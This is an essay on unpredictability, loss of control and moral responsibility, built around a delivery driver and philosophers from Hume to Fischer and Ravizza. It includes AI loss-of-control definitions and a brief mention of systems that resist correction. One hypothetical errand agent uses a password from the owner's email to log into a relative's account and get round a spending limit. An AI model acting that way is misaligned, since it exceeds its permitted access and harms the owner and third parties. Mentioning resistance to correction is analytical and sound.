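# Unpredictable agents: loss of control, unusual conduct and responsibility

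## What it means to call an agent unpredictable

An agent is a being or system that can act. People and many animals are agents, but people disagree about whether computer programs that carry out tasks are too. Most philosophers of action start from the view that to act is to do something intentionally, which is closely tied to doing it for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this view to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

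In everyday speech, the word "unpredictable" covers at least two kinds of surprising behaviour. Behaviour is uncontrolled when the agent does not control what happens, as when a person slips on ice or a machine malfunctions at random. Unusual conduct within norms is rare but breaks no relevant rule and makes good sense once we know the agent's reasons. The two call for different explanations and different judgements about responsibility.

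The ambiguity now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that need assessment, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. But a machine can be "out of control" because it is malfunctioning, or because it is capably pursuing an aim and nobody can stop it.

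On most days, a delivery driver follows her usual route. One morning a bridge is closed, so she takes an odd but legal detour through a village. Another day she has a seizure at the wheel and the van swerves. One evening, late for her last delivery, she deliberately speeds through a pedestrian street. A dispatcher tracking the van as a dot on a map is surprised by its movements all three times.

### Unpredictable to whom, and in what detail

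The detour surprises the dispatcher but not his colleague, who heard about the bridge on the radio. The driver is the same in both cases and only the forecasters' information differs, so unpredictability cannot be a property of the driver alone.

*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting how well language models will score, defines an AI system's unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any forecaster in a given family can reach with a limited budget of computing power and information. In symbols, this is the minimum of E[S(f)] over all forecasters f in the family F_b, where b is the budget and S measures the error of a forecast. One such measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

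Suppose the driver takes her usual route on 95 days in 100 and takes another on the other five because of road closures. A dispatcher who knows only her record does best by forecasting a 95% chance that she will take her usual route each day, which gives him an average Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. A colleague who reads the road notices can score zero, while someone who knows nothing about her and forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The same driver is therefore unpredictable to a different degree for each of them.

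The answer also depends on how specific the forecast is. The dispatcher cannot say which lane the van will be in at 9.14, but he can be fairly confident that the driver will be out delivering parcels, and more confident that the parcels will arrive by evening. On the day of the detour, the exact route surprises him but the outcome does not. An action can also be more predictable than its outcome, as when the driver is certain to ring the bell at number 12 but nobody knows whether anyone will answer. An insurer with records on many drivers can estimate how many will have a seizure at the wheel next year without knowing which ones. This difference between predicting a type of event and predicting a particular event matters to the law's idea of foreseeability, meaning what a person could reasonably have expected.

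A system can be unpredictable without involving chance. In a deterministic system the present state fixes every later state, but forecasters with partial information or too little time to calculate may still be unable to predict what it will do. Stokhof (2021), in *Unpredictability*, gives the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who could not predict the moves of the computer Deep Thought. In Stokhof's view, predictability in everyday dealings depends on whether an observer can survey the system's workings, which no one can do beyond a certain complexity.

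A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature determines how much chance affects each choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in practice it often does not. The company's tests of one large model, Qwen3-235B, produced 80 different completions from 1,000 identical requests, according to tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026).

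The completions differed because of traffic on the server. A server handles requests in batches, which the user cannot see, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to tip a close choice between two tokens. Software that keeps the order fixed at any load makes the sums come out the same. Level of detail matters here too, because the completions first diverged at about the 103rd token, so a forecaster who had seen one answer could have predicted the first hundred or so tokens of all the others.

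Unlike the weather, an agent can hear a prediction and defy it. If the dispatcher tells the driver that she is going to turn left at the church, she can turn right to spite him. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* argues that determinism by itself does not rule out this ability. So the dispatcher's prediction may come true if he keeps it to himself but fail if she hears it.

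### What agents usually do and what they may do

To call the detour unusual is to compare it with a norm, which may be statistical or prescriptive. A statistical norm is what agents of a kind usually do, while a prescriptive norm is what they must or may do, whether or not they usually do it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* likewise separates expectations about what people should do from statistical expectations about what they do. If nine in ten van drivers break the speed limit on the ring road, a driver who keeps to it is statistically unusual but has done nothing wrong.

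People tend to blend two meanings of "normal", the average and the ideal. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2016) asked 92 participants about 20 everyday quantities. One group gave the average amount, another the ideal amount, and a third the normal amount. For television, participants put the average at four hours a day and the normal amount at around three. The "normal" figure fell between the average and the ideal in 14 of the 20 cases, compared with about a third expected by chance. The researchers had picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the study does not show how often this blending changes people's judgements in ordinary life. It does suggest that when someone calls conduct abnormal, it is worth asking which meaning they have in mind.

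Blending the infrequent with the deviant can mislead people in either direction. An onlooker may feel that the detour is a little wrong merely because it is rare, and speeding on the ring road may come to seem all right because everyone does it. As Bear and Knobe write in the newspaper article *Caught in the normalisation trap*, separating the two takes some discipline, and mostly people do not stop to do it.

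### Control of oneself and control by others

An agent's own control is its capacity to guide its behaviour by its aims and reasons. Philosophers disagree about what this capacity is, but they can agree about plain cases. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) contrasts a premeditated crime with harm caused by a sleepwalker. On List's account, an agent has control over an action when its intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, are the causes that make the difference to what it does. The sleepwalker's movements have other kinds of causes.

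Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, makes a similar point by comparing remote control with ballistic flight. A cannon shell and a radio-controlled plane both follow the laws of physics, but somebody steers the plane in flight, while nobody steers the shell once it has left the barrel. During the seizure the van is like the shell. On the detour the driver is steering, and the causes of her choice, including the closed bridge, do not reduce her control.

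One event can also be intentional under one description and not under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a person who turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Similarly, the speeding driver intends to go fast but does not intend to frighten the people queuing outside the bakery, though she does both. The swerve during the seizure is not intentional under any description, so it is something that happens to her, not an action with unwanted side effects.

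Outside control is the ability of other people to direct, correct or stop the agent. Official definitions of AI loss of control concern this kind of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. In the EU Code of Practice, loss of control means humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the International AI Safety Report, it means that systems are outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Neither definition requires the system to have lost control of itself.

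An agent can be fully in control of itself and beyond anyone else's control. If the driver switches off her phone before she speeds through the pedestrian street, she still steers and brakes with perfect skill, but the dispatcher cannot stop her. Someone else can also have control when the agent has none. If a learner driver has a seizure in a car with dual pedals, the instructor can still brake. Both kinds of control are present when the van driver takes the detour with her phone on, and both are absent when she has the seizure alone in the van.

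Outside control also depends on who is controlling what. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they note that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The dispatcher loses control of the route on the day of the detour, but the company still delivers its parcels. They also mention the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that self-control is usually good, while control over others is often not, with slavery as the extreme case. More outside control is therefore not always better, at least when the agent is a person.

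Controlling an agent from outside does not seem to require predicting everything it does, although prediction and control are easy to confuse. The dispatcher did not foresee the detour, but he can phone the driver and call her back. A person with a stop button needs to notice trouble in time, which is much easier than forecasting every move. Uuk and colleagues say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably "predict or steer" a system. They reason that people who cannot predict a system's actions cannot reliably control them, which seems too strong given these cases. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as closely related to control but separate from it, and the driver's case supports that. Uuk and colleagues themselves distinguish a system that is merely unpredictable from one that actively resists correction, and they judge the resisting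 system much harder to recover from.

### Four cases side by side

The table takes the dispatcher's point of view and assumes that he has not heard about the bridge.

| Case | Expected? | Governed by the driver? | Within the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She has a seizure and the van swerves | No | No | No: the van crosses the centre line, though not by her choice |
| (b) She takes an odd but legal detour because a bridge has closed | No | Yes | Yes |
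| (c) She deliberately speeds through a pedestrian street | No | Yes | No |
| (d) She follows the usual route | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The seizure is uncontrolled behaviour, and the detour is unusual conduct within norms. The speeding fits neither category, because it surprises the dispatcher and breaks the rules while the driver remains in control. Sorting every surprise into "lost control" or "harmless oddity" therefore leaves it out. Medical treatment might prevent another seizure, but no improvement in the driver's control would protect the people in the pedestrian street, because she was already in control when she sped.

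The three yes-or-no columns allow eight combinations, so these four cases don't cover them all. A driver who parks on the same double yellow line every noon is predictable, in control and outside the rules. A sneeze at the wheel is usually unexpected, uncontrolled and legal.

One example is a software agent that runs errands online. It is a language model with access to a web browser and a payment card, and its owner has told it to keep the household stocked with printer ink, spend no more than a set amount and use only the owner's accounts.

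- (a) A random fault scrambles the quantity, and the shop receives an order for 61 cartridges, far over the spending limit.
- (b) The usual shop has run out, so the agent buys the same cartridge from a small stationer two towns away, within the limit.
- (c) The price has gone above the limit, and the agent logs in to a relative's staff-discount account with a password from the owner's email.
- (d) The agent orders from the usual shop.

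The answers in the table also apply to software, row by row, but the middle column is harder to fill in. For software, "governed by the agent" means roughly that the purchase follows from the aim and information the system had. List proposes to settle such questions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat the system as an agent that makes choices. Bystanders can usually see that a driver is having a seizure, but the order log contains only the number 61. The owner could repeat the errand a few times under the same conditions. If each run produces a different unreasonable number, the fault looks erratic. If it is 61 every time, the cause is consistent, perhaps a misread instruction.

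### Kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things at once. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. An actor has it if the actor is a cause of an event. Porter and colleagues test this by asking whether the actor's contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the event. The driver can be causally responsible for flattening the fence with her van during the seizure, and salt that blinded a ship's sensors can be causally responsible for the collision that followed, but this doesn't make either of them blameworthy.

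A person is answerable for something when others can justifiably demand that she account for it, whether or not she is at fault. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, ties answerability to whatever reflects a person's judgements about reasons, so nobody can sensibly ask her to justify her height or her heartbeat. The dispatcher can ask the driver why she went through the village, and "the bridge was shut" is a complete answer. She was answerable for the detour even though she did nothing blameworthy in taking it. She is not answerable for the swerve, but if a doctor had told her not to drive, she would be answerable for getting into the van.

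Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, while David Shoemaker counts three. One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer. He thinks her love reflects on who she is, although she could not give reasons for it. Smith replies that the mother's history with her son does give her reasons. Their disagreement matters little in the case of a driver choosing a road.

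Porter and colleagues propose stricter conditions for blameworthiness. The person must have caused the event by a voluntary act and without undue pressure, must have been able to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a duty or of a standard that others could reasonably expect. The speeding driver meets all of these conditions.

To be legally liable is to be open to punishment or an order to pay compensation, and a person or company can be liable without being to blame. Some offences do not require a guilty state of mind, and an employer may have to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully caused. The delivery company could owe money for injuries in the pedestrian street even if every manager had behaved well.

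Porter and colleagues take what they describe as the standard position, that an AI system can cause things and carry out tasks but cannot be morally responsible or legally liable. If the software agent orders 61 cartridges or borrows the relative's password, the people who built it, sold it or set it to work are expected to explain. Sometimes none of them had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible for harm that a machine caused, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

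## Whether responsible agents must be predictable: character against chance

People can blame the van driver for speeding through the pedestrian street only if they regard the act as hers, in a way that the swerve during the seizure was not. Philosophers disagree about what makes an act someone's own, and their answers have opposite implications for whether it can be predicted. Some hold that an act is hers when it comes from her character, so someone who knew her and her situation well enough could have predicted it. Others hold that it is hers only if she could still have done something else when she acted, so nobody, however well informed, could have been certain of it beforehand.

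This disagreement is part of an older one about free will and determinism, the thesis that the whole world is a deterministic system. Compatibilists think people can act freely even if determinism is true. Libertarians (the term is not political here) think people do act freely and that determinism must therefore be false.

### Conduct that flows from character

Hume gives the classic argument on the side of character in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, section VIII of his first *Enquiry* (1748). He uses "necessity" to mean only that motives and acts regularly go together and that people infer one from the other. He argues that everyone relies on such inferences, whatever they say about free will. For example, a prisoner planning an escape would rather work on the stone and iron of his cell than on the jailer, because he judges the jailer's nature to be more inflexible.

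Hume explains people's surprising conduct by causes that an observer may not know about. An obliging man might give a peevish reply because he has toothache or has not had his dinner. Hume compares such conduct to a stopped clock. A peasant can only say that the clock does not usually go right, whereas a clockmaker looks inside and finds a grain of dust. There are also acts that nobody can explain, not even the person who did them. Hume attributes these to a general inconstancy in human character, which he thinks may still have steady causes, as the weather does.

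The examples support the idea that surprise often comes from the observer's ignorance, but not that it always does. Dust in many stopped clocks is good evidence of dust in the next one. Hume goes further and treats the hidden cause as certain.

Hume's argument about responsibility does not need that certainty. An act is over once it is done, but we blame the person, who lasts. If the act came from nothing durable in her character, it gives others no reason to think well or badly of her, however harmful it was. If choices had no causes at all, Hume says, a man would be as innocent after the most horrid crime as at the moment of his birth. The driver's swerve certainly had a cause, but the cause did not lie in her motives or dispositions, so by this test the swerve reflects nothing about her.

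Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, used the same thought against libertarians. (Hobart was the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller.) Libertarians want a free choice to come from the self, but he argued that to the extent that nothing about the self determines the choice, it comes from nowhere. It is as though a "freakish demon" had put the decision into the person's mind, or as though his legs had carried him off where he did not want to go. Hobart accepted that determinism might have exceptions, "slight undetermined swervings" in human conduct, but he thought each would make the person slightly less free.

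Hobart did not find it demeaning to be predictable. Calling someone reliable is already a prediction about what he will do. If a man is alone in a room with £1,000 that belongs to someone else, and could pocket it without anyone finding out, an acquaintance who predicts that he will leave it alone does not insult him, but one who says that he is a free being, and so might do anything, comes close to insulting him. Hobart admitted that some predictions sting, such as "I knew you were going to say that", and thought this was because they make a mind look small and simple.

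People also say that a wrongdoer could have done otherwise, which seems hard to reconcile with determinism. Hobart answered that "could" describes a power, and that powers are conditional. On this view, the speeding driver could have taken the ring road because she would have taken it if she had wanted to. Libertarians find this too weak, since in a deterministic world the past would already have fixed what she wanted.

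In *Anglo-American Philosophies of Penal Law*, an abridged reprint of an 1876 essay, the British idealist F. H. Bradley (1911) asked what ordinary people would make of the dispute. He had little patience for either side. His "plain man" is happy for others to predict that he won't rob his employer or insult the helpless. But he is indignant if someone suggests that, because his choices are free, he might commit the foulest crimes given the chance, since they ought to have known him better. Bradley complains that libertarians make people accountable by making them "unaccountable", meaning that nobody, themselves included, can guess what they will do next. He thinks such a person is not responsible at all.

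The plain man does object to one kind of prediction. Suppose he learned at forty that somebody had worked out every event of his life before he was born, from his natural endowment and the circumstances he would meet. Bradley does not say that the man would doubt his own responsibility, but believes that he would be perplexed and "in a manner outraged". He would object to the basis of the calculation rather than its accuracy, since an acquaintance's forecasts might agree with it about every act. An acquaintance predicts from his character, which he regards as himself, while the calculation derives even his character from things that existed before he did. In a note on freedom, reprinted on the website Information Philosopher, Bradley suggests that there is more than one kind of "because". The kind that applies to a falling stone would exclude accountability, but it may not apply to a mind.

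According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Herbert Bradley's Moral and Political Philosophy*, the plain man also believes that people can initiate actions themselves, which philosophers now call agent causation. That puts him somewhere between Hume and the libertarians. Hobart would have told him not to worry about the calculation, because, as he wrote, the earth bears apples by bearing apple trees, but the trees still bear the apples.

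### Acts out of character

People often blame someone for an act that is quite unlike her, which they should not do if blame depends on character. Suppose the van driver has a clean record of twenty years and a reputation for patience, and speeds through the pedestrian street on one evening only. Few of the people she nearly hit would excuse her because the act was out of character. Criminal courts commonly treat a clean record as a reason for a lighter sentence, not as a reason to excuse a proven offence.

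Hume can explain some unusual conduct. He observes that people blame hasty acts less than deliberate ones, and explains that a hasty temper, though a lasting trait, shows itself only at intervals and does not infect the whole character. This explanation suits a sudden outburst better than the conduct of a driver who had ten minutes to think about her route. Hume could say that anything she did after so much thought must have come from some lasting principle in her that nobody had noticed, but then the only evidence for the principle would be the act it was supposed to explain.

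Hobart's account of self-reproach offers another solution. A man ashamed of a petty, irritated thought is shocked that he was capable of it even for a moment. Hobart takes him to be attributing a bad character to himself at the time of the act, which need not be his usual character.

This keeps the link between blame and character by loosening the word "character". If the word means a person's settled traits, responsible acts need not flow from character, because people are to blame for some acts that go against their settled traits. If it means whatever motives and judgements the person acted on at the time, the claim that responsible acts must flow from character is much more plausible, but it no longer implies that those who knew the person would have predicted the act. Hume's toothache case also separates prediction from character. A friend who knew about the tooth could have predicted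 the obliging man's peevish reply, even though it was out of character.

Bradley's plain man requires less for responsibility than Hume does. Bradley writes that the person who answers for an act must be the same person who did it, and that the act must have come from his will without compulsion. He must also have had enough sense to know what he was doing and to tell good from bad. None of this requires the act to be typical of him, and he may not disown any of his deeds. Many philosophers now similarly base responsibility on the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, which a person can have in full while acting quite unlike herself.

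### Openness at the moment of action

Hume and Hobart assume that a choice nothing determines is a matter of chance. The philosopher of science Karl Popper rejected that assumption in his 1965 lecture *Of Clouds and Clocks*. In the title, clocks stand for orderly, predictable systems and clouds for disorderly ones, such as a swarm of gnats. In extracts on the website Information Philosopher, Popper calls it absurd to think that nothing can lie between perfect chance and perfect determinism, and says that rational behaviour needs something intermediate.

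Popper was equally critical of attempts to derive freedom from quantum physics. The physicist Arthur Compton had described a device that amplifies a single quantum jump, an unpredictable event on the scale of atoms, until it either sets off an explosion or destroys the relay that would have triggered one. Popper remarked that tossing a penny would do just as well. At best, the device resembles a decision made by a driver or pilot who has no time to think, and he did not regard such decisions as characteristic of rational conduct.

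Popper's alternative was "plastic control", in which a partly random process produces trials and a flexible control keeps some and discards others. In people, the control consists of their aims, theories and standards, which they can criticise and revise.

Suppose five routes come to the driver's mind in a random order on the morning of the bridge closure, and she takes the first one that is legal and fast enough. Only the road through the village and the old quarry road qualify. A dispatcher who knows all this can predict which of the two she will take with at most 50% accuracy, but he can be sure that she will stay out of the pedestrian street. Chance affects which route she takes, but it does not weaken her control over whether the route is sensible.

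A defender of the character view could accept all of this, because the driver selects according to their own aims and standards. A reviewer of Popper in The Spectator (1990) made roughly this point, asking whether a decision is more the agent's own when serious desires and beliefs underlie it than when whim or accident makes the difference. The example also doesn't need real indeterminism, since a complicated deterministic shuffle would work just as well.

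Helen Steward, on the other hand, thinks open alternatives are essential. *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (Steward 2012) argues that a deterministic world would contain no agents, and so nobody to hold responsible. On the usual theory, an action is a bodily movement that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. Steward objects that this theory leaves out the agent. However good an agent's reasons and however firm her intention, she still has to act, and at that moment she has the power to act or not. By acting she settles what her body will do, which she could not do if the past had already settled it.

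Steward does not claim that agents can always do the opposite of what they do. A bored cat that has just spotted a mouse may be unable to refrain from stalking it. But it can take one path or another, go faster or slower, and stop more or less often to reassess. Agency requires only that the cat could have refrained from making those exact movements at that time. An observer may therefore be able to predict what a free agent will do but not exactly how, which is also the dispatcher's position on an ordinary day.

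Much of Steward's evidence concerns how people think. Infants as young as three months already treat animate things differently from inanimate ones, and experiments by Shaun Nichols suggest that people credit agents, but not objects, with the power to do something or not do it. Steward calls the experimental evidence limited and has doubts about how Nichols described the belief he was testing. Even strong evidence would show only that people think of agents as having open alternatives. Steward replies that such a basic way of thinking probably evolved because it is useful, and that the simplest explanation for its usefulness is that it matches something real. Compatibilists can reply that it is useful because nobody can track all the causes at work inside, say, a cat, so treating the cat's next step as open may be the best an observer can do.

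### Replaying Alice's choice

Critics of libertarianism suspect that an undetermined choice is only a chance event. Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, illustrated this worry with a thought experiment, which *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) reproduces. Alice must decide whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing in the past or the laws of nature settles which she will do. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its exact state shortly before her choice and lets it run again.

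Imagine that God replays Alice's choice 1,000 times, each time starting with the same Alice, with the same character and reasons. In van Inwagen's simplest case, she lies in about half the replays, with 48 lies and 53 truths after the first hundred or so, and 508 lies and 493 truths by the end (his figures add up to 1,001). If the chance of a lie is 50%, the share of lies will usually fall between 40% and 60% after 100 replays, and between about 47% and 53% after 1,000. The overall share of lies becomes more predictable as the replays add up, but the next replay remains as unpredictable as a coin toss.

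Notes from the University of Notre Dame trace the argument from the replays back to the original choice. If it is random whether Alice will lie on replay 5,087, it was random the first time as well. God's later replays cannot affect whether that first choice was random, so it would have been random even without them. Alice was the same before the original run, in which she told the truth, as she was before the runs in which she lied. This raises the question of what makes the truthful answer hers rather than a matter of chance.

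Garnett (2013), in *Freedom and Unpredictability*, calls this the agency problem. He separates it from the rational cost problem, which is that an undetermined agent always runs some risk of acting against her own best reasons. Solving either problem would not solve the other. Even if Alice's lie is entirely up to her, she might still be better off unable to tell it.

Defenders of libertarianism have several replies to the agency problem. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, questions whether the share of lies would settle at a stable value. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which states that in repeated independent trials with the same probability of success, the share of successes is increasingly likely to be close to that probability as the number of trials grows. The law applies only if each trial has such a probability, and whether Alice's choice has one is in dispute.

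Across the replays in the story, she could lie once, then tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on. The share of lies would be 10% after 10 replays, 91% after 100, about 9% after 1,000 and about 91% after 10,000, and would never converge. A libertarian who thinks that an act with a definite objective chance cannot be free may therefore say that free acts have no such chance.

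This removes the comparison with a weighted coin, but it does not explain why the truthful answer was Alice's. That question arises if even two runs with the same past end differently, whether or not a stable ratio ever emerges. Buchak reports that most earlier critics instead denied that an act with a definite chance must be unfree. On that view, Alice can have a 30% chance of lying and still have full control over whether she does.

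Pruss (2022) argues that the three possible results of the replays cannot all be evidence against Alice's control. If two of them are neutral or count against it, the third must be neutral or count in its favour. This blocks an argument against her control based on what an observer would see, but it will not persuade a critic who thinks that undetermined choices lack control whatever the replays show.

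Another reply is to explain what makes an undetermined act the agent's own. According to Garnett, Steward thinks the agency problem looks compelling only because libertarians have failed to do this, and she offers her account of settling as the missing explanation. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined acts they call free from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would call free.

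Suppose a machine picks "lie" or "truth" at random and moves Alice's lips accordingly. Steward can answer that Alice settles nothing in this case, because she does not move her own lips. There is a real difference between Alice moving her lips and the machine moving them, but it rests on the idea of an agent doing something, which Steward says nobody can break down into simpler events. Whether Steward's answer works depends on accepting that idea as basic.

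### The freedom to act irrationally

As for the rational cost, Garnett quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf, who asks why anyone should mind being "inescapably sane". Steward answers that a free agent needs only the power to refrain, not to decide on the opposite. In her example, Joe sees excellent reasons to move in with his girlfriend and decides to do so. It makes no sense to suppose he might have decided against it, except through a burst of irrationality, but he might easily not have decided just then.

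Garnett replies with a case in which delaying would be as irrational as refusing. A man will kill a woman's family on the count of ten unless she presses a button that sends £10 of her money to Oxfam, and he has reached nine. She loves her family and can easily spare the money. It is hard to see how she could have failed to press the button at that moment without a lapse of reason, yet the libertarian must allow that she could have if pressing it was a free act.

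Steward also argues that the risk is worth bearing, because without open alternatives there would be no agents. Garnett accepts that this argument should satisfy libertarians. It will not persuade anyone who is still undecided, because it assumes that agency requires open alternatives.

### Unpredictability as protection from other people

Compatibilists also have to explain why many people feel that a creature whose every move is obvious to ordinary observers cannot be free. Garnett calls this the unpredictability intuition. If determinism does not threaten freedom, it is puzzling that other people's ability to predict a person should matter to that person's freedom.

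Garnett's solution is that being hard to predict protects a person from control by others, and that this protection is itself a kind of freedom. In a case he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational, and threats and torture no longer work on him. Garnett argues that the man's unpredictability saves him, not his irrationality. If the robber had a manual to the drugged man's mind, he could still look up what would make the man open the safe, and do it.

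The drug reduces both the man's control over himself and the robber's control over him. Garnett holds that controlling people requires predicting their responses, but the robber could tie the man to a chair without knowing how he reasons. Unpredictability is therefore a good defence against threats and manipulation but a poor one against physical restraint.

This kind of freedom also compromises a person's rationality less than the libertarian kind does. It belongs to her conduct as a whole, so she can be perfectly predictable when a madman has counted to nine, as long as she is not that predictable in everything she does. Libertarian freedom requires more than one possible outcome in every free act, including that one.

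### The driver's surprises on each view

On either view, an observer's surprise does not show whether the agent was in control. Hume and Hobart would say the detour was unexpected only because the dispatcher knew too little. Uncontrolled behaviour can also be predictable. A doctor might have forecast the driver's seizure to the hour, and the swerve would still not have come from her motives. An uncaused choice, if there were such a thing, would not come from her motives either.

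Steward holds that both the usual route and the detour remain open to the driver until she turns the wheel, so an act's rarity is no sign that it is free. During the seizure, the driver settles nothing, whether or not her nerve cells fire genuinely by chance.

Hobart and Steward disagree most sharply about a choice that the driver's character and reasons leave open, such as whether to go left or right at a fork when both roads suit her equally well. Hobart would have to count any real chance in that choice as a small loss of control, while Steward would count the choice as an ordinary exercise of control. The dispatcher could not tell which of them is right by watching the van, because a sufficiently complicated deterministic process could produce the same record of lefts and rights.

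## Control as an intelligible response to reasons

Hobart and Steward disagree about the fork in the road, but both would say that the driver controlled the detour but not the swerve. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain this difference without deciding whether the world is deterministic. Roughly, they hold that an agent controls an act if the process that produced it responds to reasons in a way that makes sense. The driver would have kept to her usual route if she had heard that the bridge was open again, whereas nothing she could have heard during the seizure would have led her to straighten the van.

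### Frankfurt's coasting driver

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt asked what distinguishes an action from a mere movement of the body. He answered that it is whether the person guides the movement while it is happening, rather than the movement's earlier causes. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), Di Nucci defends this answer and quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with the speed and direction, so he does nothing. He is still guiding the car, because he is prepared and able to intervene if necessary.

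A bodily movement can correct its own course without the person guiding it. In Carter's summary of Frankfurt, the widening of a pupil as the light fades is purposive, but the person does not guide it.

Guidance depends partly on what would happen if something went wrong. For a few seconds, a van with an unconscious driver could roll down a hill along exactly the same path as one whose driver is content to let it roll. Only the second driver is guiding the van, because only that driver could brake if a dog ran into the road.

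However, guidance is not enough for responsibility. Someone with an irresistible craving may prepare and take a drug with a steady hand, correcting every small slip. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) agree with Frankfurt that an addict who gives in because he knows resistance is futile is not morally responsible for taking the drug, provided that he was not responsible for becoming addicted. His decision to take the drug does not respond to reasons for leaving it alone, even though he controls his movements.

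### Control without alternatives

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. An agent has regulative control if she really could have chosen and done something else, as libertarians require. She has guidance control if she directs her behaviour in a certain way, whether or not she had an alternative. Fischer thinks that responsibility requires only guidance control.

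The main support for this view is a kind of thought experiment that Frankfurt invented. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) gives a version in which two people commit murder for the same reasons and in the same way. Unknown to one of them, a neuroscientist stands by to make her go through with it if she shows any sign of wavering. She never wavers, so the neuroscientist does nothing. She could not have avoided the murder, yet she seems just as blameworthy as the other killer.

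Critics reply that the agent did have an alternative, because she could at least have begun to waver. Fischer answers that the sign of wavering might be as slight as a blush or a furrowed brow, and that the mere possibility of an involuntary blush could not make someone responsible who otherwise was not. He admits that this is an appeal to intuition, not a proof. It may well fail to persuade Steward's readers, because on her view an agent who settles nothing is not acting at all.

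In Fischer and Ravizza's definition, an agent has guidance control of an act if and only if it results from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A "mechanism" is the process that leads to the act, such as deliberation. They test the process rather than the whole person because a different process might take over in other circumstances. If the murderer had wavered, the neuroscientist's interference would have produced the killing. To judge the actual killing, we keep her ordinary deliberation fixed and ask how it would have responded to other reasons.

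The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make their mechanisms their own by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly resent or thank them for what they do. These beliefs must be appropriately based on the evidence. Alfred Mele objected with the case of Phil, a philosopher who has concluded that nobody is ever morally responsible but who otherwise lives and decides like anyone else. On the original theory, Phil is not responsible because he holds this opinion. Fischer later said he was willing to drop the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets of blame. That seems wise, since otherwise people could escape blame by becoming convinced that nobody is responsible.

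### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

*Responsibility and Control* sets out three standards for how well the process must respond to reasons. A process is strongly responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, choose accordingly and act on the choice. Recognising reasons is called receptivity, and turning them into choices and actions is called reactivity.

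Strong responsiveness is too strict a condition for responsibility. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a critical paper on the theory, gives the example of a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong, feels a resistible desire to steal, and steals anyway. He recognised a sufficient reason not to steal but did not act on it, so his deliberation was not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, anyone who knowingly did what they had sufficient reason not to do would be excused.

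Weak responsiveness requires much less. While the process stays the same, there need only be one possible scenario in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises it and does otherwise. Suppose a shoplifter would put the item back only if a teenager in the café next door were reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye*. He would see that as a reason not to steal, but he would not stop for a guard, a crying shopkeeper or the prospect of prison. He passes the weak test, yet he hardly seems to be in control of what he does.

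Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. Adding more reasons of the same sort would not solve it. As Michael McKenna notes, a pattern that includes a Yankees cap, a Beatles song and a smell of garlic is just as perverse as one that includes only the cap. Nor would it help if the shoplifter were predictable. A store detective who knew about the novel could predict every theft and still have good reason to think that something was wrong with the man.

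Moderate responsiveness is meant to lie between these standards. It requires a regular pattern of receptivity, including receptivity to some moral reasons, but only weak reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, state the definition of regular receptivity in two parts:

1. There are possible scenarios in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason.
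2. Together, these scenarios form an "understandable pattern" of recognising reasons.

Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, so she meets the first part. But if she would not have recognised $6 million as a sufficient reason, she fails the second part, unless she can explain the difference in a way that makes sense.

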